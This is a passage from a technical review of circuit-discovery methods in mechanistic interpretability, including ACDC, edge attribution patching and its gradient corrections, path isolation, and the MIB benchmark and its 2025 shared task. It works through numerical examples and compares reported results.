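A person has to choose what to test, because testing everything takes too many runs. Each head in GPT-2 small has three inputs and can receive information from every earlier component, which gives about 32,000 connections. The results of steps 1 and 2 of path patching can be reused for all of them, but steps 3 and 4 must be repeated for each connection. With 200 pairs of prompts, repeating those two steps would take 12.8 million runs.

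Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole network and works back from the output, removing connections as it goes:

1. Take a connection into the current component and replace what it carries with its counterfactual value.
2. Run the model and measure how far its predicted probabilities are from those of the full model. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
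3. If the divergence has grown by less than a chosen threshold, leave the connection out for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Go on to the next connection, and then to the next component.

Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and the divergence so far is 0.050. If cutting a connection raises the divergence to 0.054, the connection is removed, because the increase of 0.004 is below the threshold. If cutting the next one raises it to 0.120, an increase of 0.066, that connection is kept.

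One test used the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It was less successful on the IOI task, where the circuit of Wang and colleagues corresponds to 1,041 connections. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference as the measure, ACDC missed the negative name movers, because removing a component that lowers the logit difference counts as an improvement. When they used the KL divergence, ACDC found them only at very small thresholds.

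ACDC also misses some redundant connections. If either of two connections is enough on its own, ACDC removes the one it tests first and keeps only the other.

### Edge attribution patching

ACDC still needs a run for every connection, or edge. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) replaced these runs with a gradient estimate called edge attribution patching (EAP).

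The derivation relies on the residual stream being a sum. Leaving aside the rescaling that models apply before each block, changing only what the sender u contributes to a receiver v changes v's input by the change in u's output, z_u:

z_u(counterfactual) − z_u(original)

With x_v standing for v's input, the first-order approximation then gives the effect on the logit difference F:

change in F ≈ [z_u(counterfactual) − z_u(original)] · ∂F/∂x_v

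The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose the sender's output is (2.0, 0.5) on the original prompt and (0.5, 1.0) on the counterfactual one, and the gradient at the receiver is (0.8, −0.4). The sender's change is (−1.5, 0.5), and the estimated effect is −1.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = −1.4. For another receiver with a gradient of (0.1, 0.2), the same sender's estimated effect is −0.05.

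This saves so much computation because the first factor depends only on the sender and the second only on the receiver. Two forward passes give the changes for all senders and one backward pass gives the gradients for all receivers, leaving only multiplication. Syed and colleagues then rank the connections by absolute score and keep the top k. Some later descriptions, including the one in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), subtract in the opposite order, so a positive score means the connection helps.

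EAP can't use the KL divergence as its measure. The divergence between the model and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient there is also zero and every connection would score zero. With the logit difference and similar measures, EAP did better than ACDC on two of three tasks at recovering circuits people had found by hand, even though its estimates for single connections can be very inaccurate.

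EAP-IG, a later version, uses integrated gradients to reduce such errors. It still uses the sender's change, but multiplies it by the average gradient between the two prompts. If the average gradient at the first receiver above were (0.4, −0.2), its score would shrink from −1.4 to −0.7. Even with the extra backward passes, EAP-IG takes a tiny fraction of the compute that ACDC does. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two variants. EAP-IG-inputs gradually shifts the token vectors at the start of the model from one prompt's values to the other's, which changes the later activations too. EAP-IG-activations shifts the internal activations directly.

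These automatic methods also leave out token position, which Wang and colleagues had included. In the IOI circuit, the duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and the name movers act at the end of the sentence. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing methods treat a circuit as if it were the same at every position.

### Isolating a single path

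A score for a connection still combines several paths. In the invented example, path patching from head A to head B's query lowered the logit difference by 2.4. Step 4 recomputes everything after head B, so the 2.4 includes every route by which head B affects the output. Perhaps 1.0 comes from head B's direct effect on the output and 1.4 from its effect through a later head C.

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, score each complete path separately. Their method, Isolating Path Effects, passes a change along one path and ignores every other consequence of it. For a path from component a through b and c to the output, the calculation is:

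- Δa = a's counterfactual output − a's original output
- Δb = b(original input + Δa) − b(original input)
- Δc = c(original input + Δb) − c(original input)

Adding Δc to the final residual stream and computing the logits gives the effect of the path. The only change each component receives is the one from the component before it. In the example, the method would give −1.0 for the path from A through B to the output and −1.4 for the path from A through B and C. Setting Δa to minus a's original output removes the path instead of substituting counterfactual information.

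Brunello and colleagues present this as a difference from existing path patching, which alters a whole set of paths that share a connection. Wang and colleagues' procedure does work that way, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues could already change one path at a time by giving it its own copy of the input. They had no efficient way to search for the important paths, however. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) does the opposite, keeping the original information on one path through the layers and setting the layers in between to their counterfactual values, to test whether the path is sufficient.

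A search is needed because there are too many paths to test them all. At each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them, and then go through the MLP block or skip it. That gives 26 options per layer and 26¹², or nearly 10¹⁷, paths in total, even without counting token positions. Brunello and colleagues start at the output and extend a partial path backwards only if its effect exceeds a threshold. They assume that no complete path contributes more than the partial path it extends. This assumption can fail when two inputs to a component cancel out, because the component then seems unimportant and the search drops both paths.

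On the IOI task, the method found 97.5% of the components in the circuit of Wang and colleagues but only 47.6% of the connections. Lowering the threshold finds more connections, but the computation required grows exponentially. In a benchmark of circuit methods, it did well on GPT-2 small and poorly on Qwen-2.5, which has more layers. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search stopped too early on Qwen-2.5. The benchmark accepts scores only for components and connections, so they had to add up the scores of all paths that share a connection, and the results no longer distinguished between those paths.

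## When fast gradient estimates go wrong, and how they are corrected

Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the effect of a patch instead of running the patched model, but a gradient describes only how the output responds to very small changes. Suppose the output depends on one activation a as M(a) = a², and patching changes a from 1 to 2. The output rises from 1 to 4, a true change of 3. The gradient at 1 is 2, so attribution patching predicts a change of 2 × 1 = 2. This estimate is too low because the gradient grows from 2 to 4 as a increases. The rate at which the gradient changes, called the curvature, is 2 here. Adding half the curvature times the square of the change in a gives 2 + ½ × 2 × 1² = 3, which is exact.

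Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, apply this correction to language models. If patching changes an activation vector by δ, then

true effect = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term is the attribution patching estimate. The second term corrects for curvature, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. The remainder arises because the curvature also changes along the patch. It is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L is an upper bound on how fast the curvature changes. When Zhang and Wang estimated L from three points along each patch, the remainder stayed within this bound in 82% of cases for GPT-2 and 95% for Gemma-2-2B.

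Dividing the size of the second term by the size of the first gives their reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |∇M · δ|)

In the example, R = 2 / (2 × 2) = 0.5, and the error is indeed half the size of the estimate. A score near 1 means the missing curvature may be as large as the estimate.

### Curvature from the rest of the network

A correction that needs less compute would use only the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang tried this and got errors above 750%, worse than with no correction. Across three model families, the curvature of the final output was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A change in one neuron passes through later attention heads, normalisation steps and MLP blocks, and most of the curvature comes from these later components.

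For an activation of 4,096 numbers, H has nearly 17 million entries. The correction needs only the Hessian-vector product (HVP) Hδ, which standard software can compute without building H:

1. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to the activation, keeping a record of the calculation.
2. Take the dot product of this gradient with δ, which gives a single number, and compute the gradient of that number. The result is Hδ.
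3. Take the dot product of Hδ with δ, halve it, and add it to the original estimate.

On Pythia-410M this took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

A single correction can be far off when the patch is large. Multi-step HVP therefore divides the patch into K equal steps and computes a new gradient and curvature at the start of each. With M(a) = a³, patching from 1 to 2 changes the output by 7. The gradient alone predicts 3, and one correction raises this to 6. Two half-steps give 2.25 + 4.5 = 6.75. Doubling the number of steps cuts the error from 1 to 0.25, in line with the general error bound, which shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

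### How much the correction helps

Zhang and Wang tested five model families (GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, factual completion and "greater than", in which the model completes a year. The output they measured was the log-probability of the correct next token. This table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

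| Model and task | Attribution patching | HVP | Five-step HVP | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

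The largest reduction in error on Llama-3.1-8B was 82%, on the IOI task. The same method reduced the error by only 8% on factual completion. On Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error because the patches were too large for that correction.

The integrated gradients in this comparison change one head at a time and hold the others fixed, so with enough steps they should converge to the exact effect. But on Pythia-410M the error was 18.5% with 35 steps, no better than with ten, so too few steps can't be the whole reason for the remaining error.

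How much a single HVP helps also depends on the component. In a broader test, it reduced the typical error by 72% to 90% for attention heads, by 56% to 67% for neurons patched before their activation function, and by only 2% to 7% for neurons patched after it. The estimates for that last group were already accurate to within about 6%.

With ten backward passes per head, five-step HVP beat integrated gradients on two of nine tasks and tied on the other seven. Zhang and Wang also report that HVP was more accurate on Pythia-410M with 3.5 times less compute, but they compared it with 35-step integrated gradients, whose extra steps brought no benefit.

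They did not run integrated gradients on the largest models because they estimated that it would take about 25 GPU-days per task, compared with 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for HVP. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so integrated gradients with ten steps per head would need 10,240 backward passes for each prompt. Exact activation patching, which integrated gradients are supposed to approximate, would need only 1,024 forward passes.

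More accurate estimates also helped to identify the important heads. On the IOI task in GPT-2, attribution patching found 95% of the 20 heads with the largest true effects, and HVP found all of them. On the "greater than" task, five-step HVP raised the overlap for the top five heads from 70.1% to 83.2%. Head 4.11, part of the known IOI circuit, has a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, while HVP estimated 0.404 and ranked it 12th. Its reliability score was (0.404 − 0.174) / 0.174 = 1.32, a clear sign that the attribution patching estimate was unreliable. The ranking of all 144 heads hardly changed, so the more accurate estimates mainly help to decide which borderline heads to include in a circuit.

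### Screen, flag and fix

Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the estimates that look unreliable:

1. Screen all components with attribution patching.
2. Flag those whose reliability score exceeds a threshold, such as 0.3.
3. Fix the flagged estimates with HVP and keep the others.

On the IOI task in GPT-2, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with a reported 28% of the computation. At 0.3, the procedure flagged 7% to 19% of components in three other models and reduced the median error by only 10% to 30%.

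The reported saving is doubtful because the score contains δᵀHδ, the quantity needed for the correction. After computing a component's score, one can correct its estimate with almost no extra computation. Flagging saves work only when the correction takes more computation, as with multi-step HVP or an exact patch.

The score catches most of the bad estimates but also raises many false alarms. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. The score worked much better when the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest effects was excluded.

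### Patching several components together

All these corrections are meant to estimate the effect of patching one component alone. Suppose the output is a × b and patching changes both a and b from 1 to 2. Changing either one alone raises the output by 1, but changing both raises it by 3. Even though each separate effect is exactly right, their sum is too low by 1 because a and b interact. Such interactions can matter a lot when testing a circuit, which involves ablating many components at once. Measuring them all would take a number of HVPs that grows with the square of the number of components.

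Interactions also limit how fast the correction can be. To save time, Zhang and Wang describe putting the changes to all components into one HVP and taking each component's part of the result. In the example, this adds half of the interaction to each score, giving 1.5 and 1.5. The scores now add up to the correct total, but neither equals the effect of patching that component alone.

Correcting components individually avoids this, but Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found it slow when they timed several methods on Gemma-2-9B in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. These are their results for the IOI task on layers of 14,336 neurons. The error is the total error as a share of the total effect.

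| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| HVP on 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step HVP on 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| GUIDED-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 125.2 |

Five-step HVP on 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. The paper's own method, GUIDED-AP, instead uses 256 exact patches per layer. It uses 64 of them to measure the error on a representative sample of neurons, then adds the median error to the estimate for every neuron it has not patched. If the median error is 0.02, an estimate of 0.10 becomes 0.12. This works because the errors on a given prompt often have the same sign. The other 192 patches replace the largest estimates with exact values.

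On three tasks, GUIDED-AP had 17% to 26% less error than a method that spent the same time checking only the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. Using the median error of the largest estimates instead increased the error in eight of nine settings. A second version learns each head's typical error from earlier prompts. It reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but increased it by 52% on the IOI task in Qwen2.5-7B.

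### Changing the gradient rule

Other researchers keep the single backward pass but change how it treats certain operations. An early example is AtP\*, by Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), who identified two ways that important components can get scores near zero. According to Zhang and Wang, one occurs when a patch moves an activation into a different region of a nonlinear function, and the other when positive and negative effects cancel. In Zhang and Wang's implementation, AtP\* reduced the error for attention heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.9%, compared with 1.0% for HVP.

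Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, focus on what they call attention self-repair, where the remaining positions can compensate for a removed score. An attention head uses the softmax function to turn its raw scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose three positions have weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. Removing the first score moves all the weight to the second position, and the output is still 1. Removing the first two scores moves all the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

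The gradient misses these scores too. For raw score j it is

s(j) × Σ s(k) × (g(j) − g(k))

where s stands for the weights, g for the effect of each weight on the output, and the sum runs over all other positions k. If every position with a sizeable weight has the same effect, the differences are zero and the gradient almost vanishes. Their method, GIM, recalculates the softmax in the backward pass with a higher temperature, which makes the weights more even. At a temperature of 2, weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 become about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.07. The product of the first and third weights rises from 0.005 to 0.031, so the gradient no longer almost disappears.

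GIM also treats the scaling factor in each normalisation step as a constant, because otherwise removing one component seems to make the others grow. It halves the gradient where the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. For example, if a query is 4x and a key is 5x, their product at x = 3 is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting x to 0 lowers the product by 180, but the gradient estimate is 360 because it counts the effect through each factor in full.

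Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input they examined. But when they tested GIM on input words with each of its changes removed in turn, removing the softmax change usually made the least difference. With Gemma-2-2B on a question-answering dataset, GIM's faithfulness score was 0.59. It fell to 0.53 without the softmax change, to 0.37 without the constant scaling factor, and to 0.09 without the halving.

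*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, the approach that AttnLRP applies to prompts. RelP aims to keep the total score the same from layer to layer, so it treats parts of the nonlinear operations as constant. For example, the activation function SiLU multiplies its input x by a factor σ(x) between 0 and 1, and RelP holds that factor fixed.

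At x = −1.28, SiLU has a value of −0.278 and a gradient of almost zero. Patching x to 0 raises the output by 0.278, but attribution patching predicts almost no change. RelP multiplies the change in x by the fixed factor, 0.2176, and predicts a rise of 1.28 × 0.2176 = 0.278. This prediction is exact because x is patched to zero. If x changes to 1.28 instead, the output rises by 1.28, but RelP predicts a rise of only 0.56.

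Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with exact activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. The table shows each method's correlation with the exact results, attribution patching first, for four of their eight models.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
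| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP takes no more passes than attribution patching. Its advantage was usually smaller for attention outputs, perhaps because these experiments did not use a special rule for attention. The correlations were also much lower on Qwen2-7B, the largest model. Scores can correlate highly and still be the wrong size, since doubling every score would leave the correlation unchanged.

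### Why the explanations disagree

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to how the later part of the network responds. They call earlier fixes, including AtP\* and GIM, incomplete because these use only local information. Edin and colleagues blame interactions that hide important components, while Rezaei Jafari and colleagues blame noisy gradients in deep, nonlinear networks.

These explanations overlap, because the later network consists largely of the softmaxes, normalisation steps and activation functions whose gradients GIM and RelP change. The failed local correction used only the curvature of the patched neuron, which neither method relies on, so its failure is not evidence against them.

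HVP and GIM differ more fundamentally in what their attribution scores are meant to predict. HVP estimates the effect of patching one component, including any self-repair, so if another position compensates, the correct score is close to zero. GIM is meant to estimate what would happen if the redundant attention scores changed together. Edin and colleagues accept that this is right only when a change affects all of those scores, and GIM assumes that it does.

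In Zhang and Wang's test on the five most important heads, GIM was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. For GPT-2 on IOI, GIM's error was 55%, compared with 18% for attribution patching. But on Mueller and colleagues' circuit benchmark, which ablates many connections together, GIM scored higher on CPR than five-step HVP in five of the six settings that both papers report, and the same in the sixth. Scoring each component more accurately on its own does not necessarily produce a better circuit. Zhang and Wang left RelP out of their main comparison, so it is unclear how RelP would compare with HVP.

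### Doing without counterfactual prompts

All of these methods still depend on the choice of counterfactual prompt. The ranking method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Patching* does not. Called Spectral Circuit Analysis, it uses gradients with respect to the model's weights instead of its activations:

1. Take 100 examples of a task, compute the gradient for five paraphrases of each, and average the five, so that effects of the wording tend to cancel.
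2. For the attention heads in each layer, use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the gradients' total squared size. Do the same for each MLP block.
3. Give a head a high score if the gradients in its layer point in similar directions across examples and the head accounts for a large share of the directions found in step 2.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the new method ranked heads at least about as well as EAP and two versions of EAP-IG. On four of them, it did best among the first ten heads. Ranking heads by the size or the consistency of the same gradients worked much worse, so the decomposition in step 2 seems essential. On the IOI task, the new method's top ten heads all belonged to the known circuit, but so did the top ten from EAP-IG.

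The method still needs paraphrases and a measure of success, such as the logit difference between a right and a wrong answer. The researchers also used counterfactual prompts to test the rankings. The scores can't be negative, so they don't show whether a head promotes the right name or suppresses it, or how far the output would move if someone patched the head.

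## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers who propose a method for finding circuits usually choose their own models, prompts and ablations to test it, so their results are hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues, standardizes these choices. It has two tracks. The circuit track compares methods for finding the components and connections that matter for a task. The causal variable track compares methods for finding where a model represents a particular quantity, such as whether to carry the one in an addition.

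### Tasks, models and test sets

Both tracks draw on the same four tasks.

| Task | Example | A counterfactual for it | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to | The same sentence with **Bob** giving the apple | 40,000 |
| Arithmetic | The sum of 27 and 64 is | The sum of 42 and 29 is | about 75,000 |
| Multiple choice (MCQA) | A box is brown. What color is a box? (four choices) | The same question with the choices reordered or relabelled | 260 |
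| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) | How does a tiger get stripes? (four choices) | The same question with the choices reordered or relabelled | about 7,500 |

Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because many researchers had already studied them. They chose the other two tasks, which few had studied, to check whether progress on familiar tasks carries over to new ones. ARC consists of school science questions, split into an easy and a challenging part that the benchmark scores separately.

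The benchmark uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). According to Arad and colleagues, it concentrates on tasks that a model gets right at least 75% of the time. GPT-2 small, for example, answers only 6% of the MCQA questions correctly, so it is used only for IOI. The circuit track excludes Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 from the arithmetic task because they split numbers into single digits. These exclusions leave eleven model-task pairs.

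Every prompt comes with fixed counterfactuals. Researchers develop their methods on public data, but official scores are computed on a private test set. For IOI, the private set contains names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

### Two aims behind one word

Before MIB, researchers used "faithfulness" for two aims. Some wanted to find the components that help a model do a task, while others wanted to find every component that affects its performance, including those that worsen it. These aims conflict over the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, since a circuit without them performs better but describes the model less accurately.

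Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that perform well, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) rewards circuits that behave like the full model:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

Here f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a share k of the model's connections, and both integrals run from 0 to 1. CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher values are better. CMD is the area between that curve and the line at 1, so its best value is 0. In practice, the benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and joins the points with straight lines.

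The following invented example uses fewer sizes.

| Share of connections kept | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method A | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.07 | 0.25 |
| Faithfulness, method B | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

For method A, the four strips under the curve have areas of 0.03, 0.08, 0.36 and 0.60, which add up to a CPR of 1.07. The curve's distances from 1 are 1, 0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0, so the strips for CMD have areas of 0.07, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10, which add up to a CMD of 0.25. Method A has the better CPR, but method B has the better CMD.

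Method A's CPR exceeds 1 because its circuit at half size does better than the full model. Suppose the components that favour the right answer add 5.6 to the logit difference and those that oppose it subtract 1.6, so the full model scores 4.0. If the empty circuit scores 0, a circuit with only the helpful components has a faithfulness of 5.6 / 4.0 = 1.4. When computing CPR, Mueller and colleagues add the connections with the highest scores first, which leaves the harmful ones until last. For CMD, they rank connections by absolute score, so strongly harmful ones also enter early. On IOI in Gemma-2, EAP-IG-inputs reached a CPR of 3.20, so its circuits had on average more than three times the faithfulness of the full model.

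A method whose circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model would still get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, because the curve rises from 0 at half size to 1 at full size. Random scores give values close to these. Circuits with more than half of the connections cover half the width of the curve, while circuits with less than 1% cover only a hundredth of it. CPR and CMD therefore give little weight to very small circuits, which are the easiest to study.

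### Counting size fairly

Some methods score connections, others whole components, and others single numbers within a component's output. To compare their circuits, the benchmark uses a weighted edge count:

size = sum over connections of (share of the sender's output that the circuit includes)

Including a whole component counts as including all its outgoing connections. If a circuit includes only 16 of the 64 numbers in the output of a component with 40 outgoing connections, that counts as 40 × 16/64 = 10 connections. This puts methods that score components at a disadvantage, because including a whole component for one useful connection adds the other 39 to the count. On the easy ARC questions in Llama-3.1, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.11 when it scored connections and 0.69 when it scored parts of components.

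### A model with a known circuit

Nobody knows the correct circuit for a real language model, so CPR and CMD don't measure how closely a circuit matches it. Mueller and colleagues therefore trained a small transformer, with six layers and four heads per layer, to perform IOI through a circuit they had specified in advance. They followed the method of an earlier benchmark, InterpBench, and report the model's results under that name.

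The measure here is AUROC, the probability that a random connection from the circuit scores higher than a random connection outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. If the two connections in a circuit score 0.9 and 0.4 and the three outside it score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the circuit connection scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

EAP-IG-activations did best on this model, with 0.81. Plain EAP scored 0.73 with counterfactual ablation and 0.78 with mean ablation. On IOI in GPT-2 small, counterfactual ablation did better, with a CMD of 0.03 compared with 0.29 for mean ablation. The benchmark computes CMD using counterfactual ablation, which favours methods that also use it and may explain much of the gap.

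The trained model is also MIB's only test of whether a circuit is complete. For the real models, Mueller and colleagues chose not to measure performance after removing the circuit. Removing only part of a circuit can ruin performance, so a low score would be weak evidence that the circuit was complete.

### The 2025 shared task

Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG-inputs did best on average among existing methods. The organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting neural networks for language, then used MIB for a public competition. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track.

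In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined existing methods into ensembles. Their parallel ensemble averages the scores that EAP, EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations give each connection. Their sequential ensemble uses the EAP-IG-inputs scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a method that learns which connections to keep. A hybrid averages the edge-pruning scores with the other three sets.

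Nikankin and colleagues changed how to build a circuit from the scores. They noticed that EAP-IG can give the same connection a positive score on some examples and a negative score on others. Their entry combined three changes:

1. Recompute the scores on random resamples of the training data, and drop connections whose sign is unstable.
2. Fill a fixed proportion of the circuit with the highest positive scores and the rest by absolute size.
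3. Choose the whole circuit at once with integer linear programming, a standard technique for optimising yes-or-no choices under constraints, instead of adding connections one by one.

Brunello and colleagues entered Isolating Path Effects (IPE), which scores complete paths. The table compares the main entries with existing methods on three model-task pairs.

| Method | CPR, IOI, GPT-2 | CPR, IOI, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | CMD, IOI, GPT-2 | CMD, IOI, Qwen-2.5 |
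|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of connections | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Stability filter with integer programming | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
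| IPE | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.57 |

The hybrid ensemble had the highest CPR in all three cases, although the parallel ensemble tied with it on IOI in Qwen-2.5. The stability filter did well on CMD, scoring 0.08 or lower on eight of its nine model-task pairs. The exception was MCQA in Llama-3.1, where it scored 0.45 and plain EAP scored 0.09. IPE came close to the ensembles on GPT-2 small but was barely better than random scores on IOI in Qwen-2.5.

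Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen-2.5, given that EAP and EAP-IG are approximations of it. On the model with a known circuit, its AUROC was only 0.28, well below guessing. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it takes so long, which may partly explain the result. They also note that it misses interactions between connections because it tests them one at a time. But Uniform Gradient Sampling, which considers many connections at once, did not come first either.

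Arad and colleagues see no clear winner, since the best method depends on the metric. Missing results make it harder to choose one. The ensembles and IPE have CPR results for only three of the eleven pairs, and none for Gemma-2 or Llama-3.1. The organisers did not measure running time, and a missing result doesn't necessarily mean that a method is slow, because the team may have lacked memory or access to hardware before the deadline.

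Small differences on MCQA also deserve little weight, because its private test set has only 50 questions. Plain EAP's CMD for Llama-3.1 on this task changed from 0.18 in the benchmark's first preprint to 0.09 in the conference version, a change larger than the gap between many of the leading methods.

### Relevance patching on the benchmark

The organisers kept the leaderboard open after the competition, and other researchers have used MIB to test their own methods. Arora and colleagues tested relevance patching (RelP) by substituting its coefficients for the gradients in EAP and EAP-IG-inputs. They left the other settings unchanged and reported the better variant. The table gives the CMD for Llama-3.1, the only model they tested on MIB.

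| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | MCQA | ARC, easy | ARC, challenging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

RelP was best or tied for best on three of the five tasks, but its average was no better than that of plain EAP, and reporting the better of two variants gives it a slight advantage. RelP's large gains in accuracy for single components therefore did not lead to clearly better circuits on this benchmark. Arora and colleagues still call it the best-performing method on the benchmark. They did not report CPR.

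### The same circuits under different tests

CircuitKIT, a software library by Seth and colleagues, offers thirteen circuit methods in a common format. In July 2026 they published a comparison of six of these methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. It includes running times, which the shared task lacked. EAP-GP, one of the six, resembles EAP-IG but averages the gradient along a path adapted to the model instead of along a straight line. IBCircuit learns through training which components to keep. CD-T splits every activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the network.

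| Method | Faithfulness, counterfactual patching | Faithfulness, zero ablation | Known heads in the top 15 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 | 87 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 | 140 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 | 3,322 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 | 63 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 | 25 |

The times cover both finding the circuit and testing it. EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP all have a perfect score under counterfactual patching, but their scores differ widely under zero ablation. The patching test was also easy, because each circuit kept 70% of the components. CD-T found none of the 15 known heads in the comparison, yet its circuit was highly faithful under both ablations. Twelve of its top 15 components were MLP blocks, which can't match a list of only attention heads. The set-up put ACDC at a disadvantage, because Seth and colleagues had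 to convert the connections it selects into a fixed number of components. They used a single random seed and do not present the results as a general ranking.

Another of their experiments shows that the two tests can give very different results. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, they looked for a circuit responsible for refusing harmful requests. The circuit preserved 85% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests when they replaced the activations outside it with counterfactual values. When they set those activations to zero instead, the model leaned further towards complying with a harmful request than the intact model did with a harmless one.

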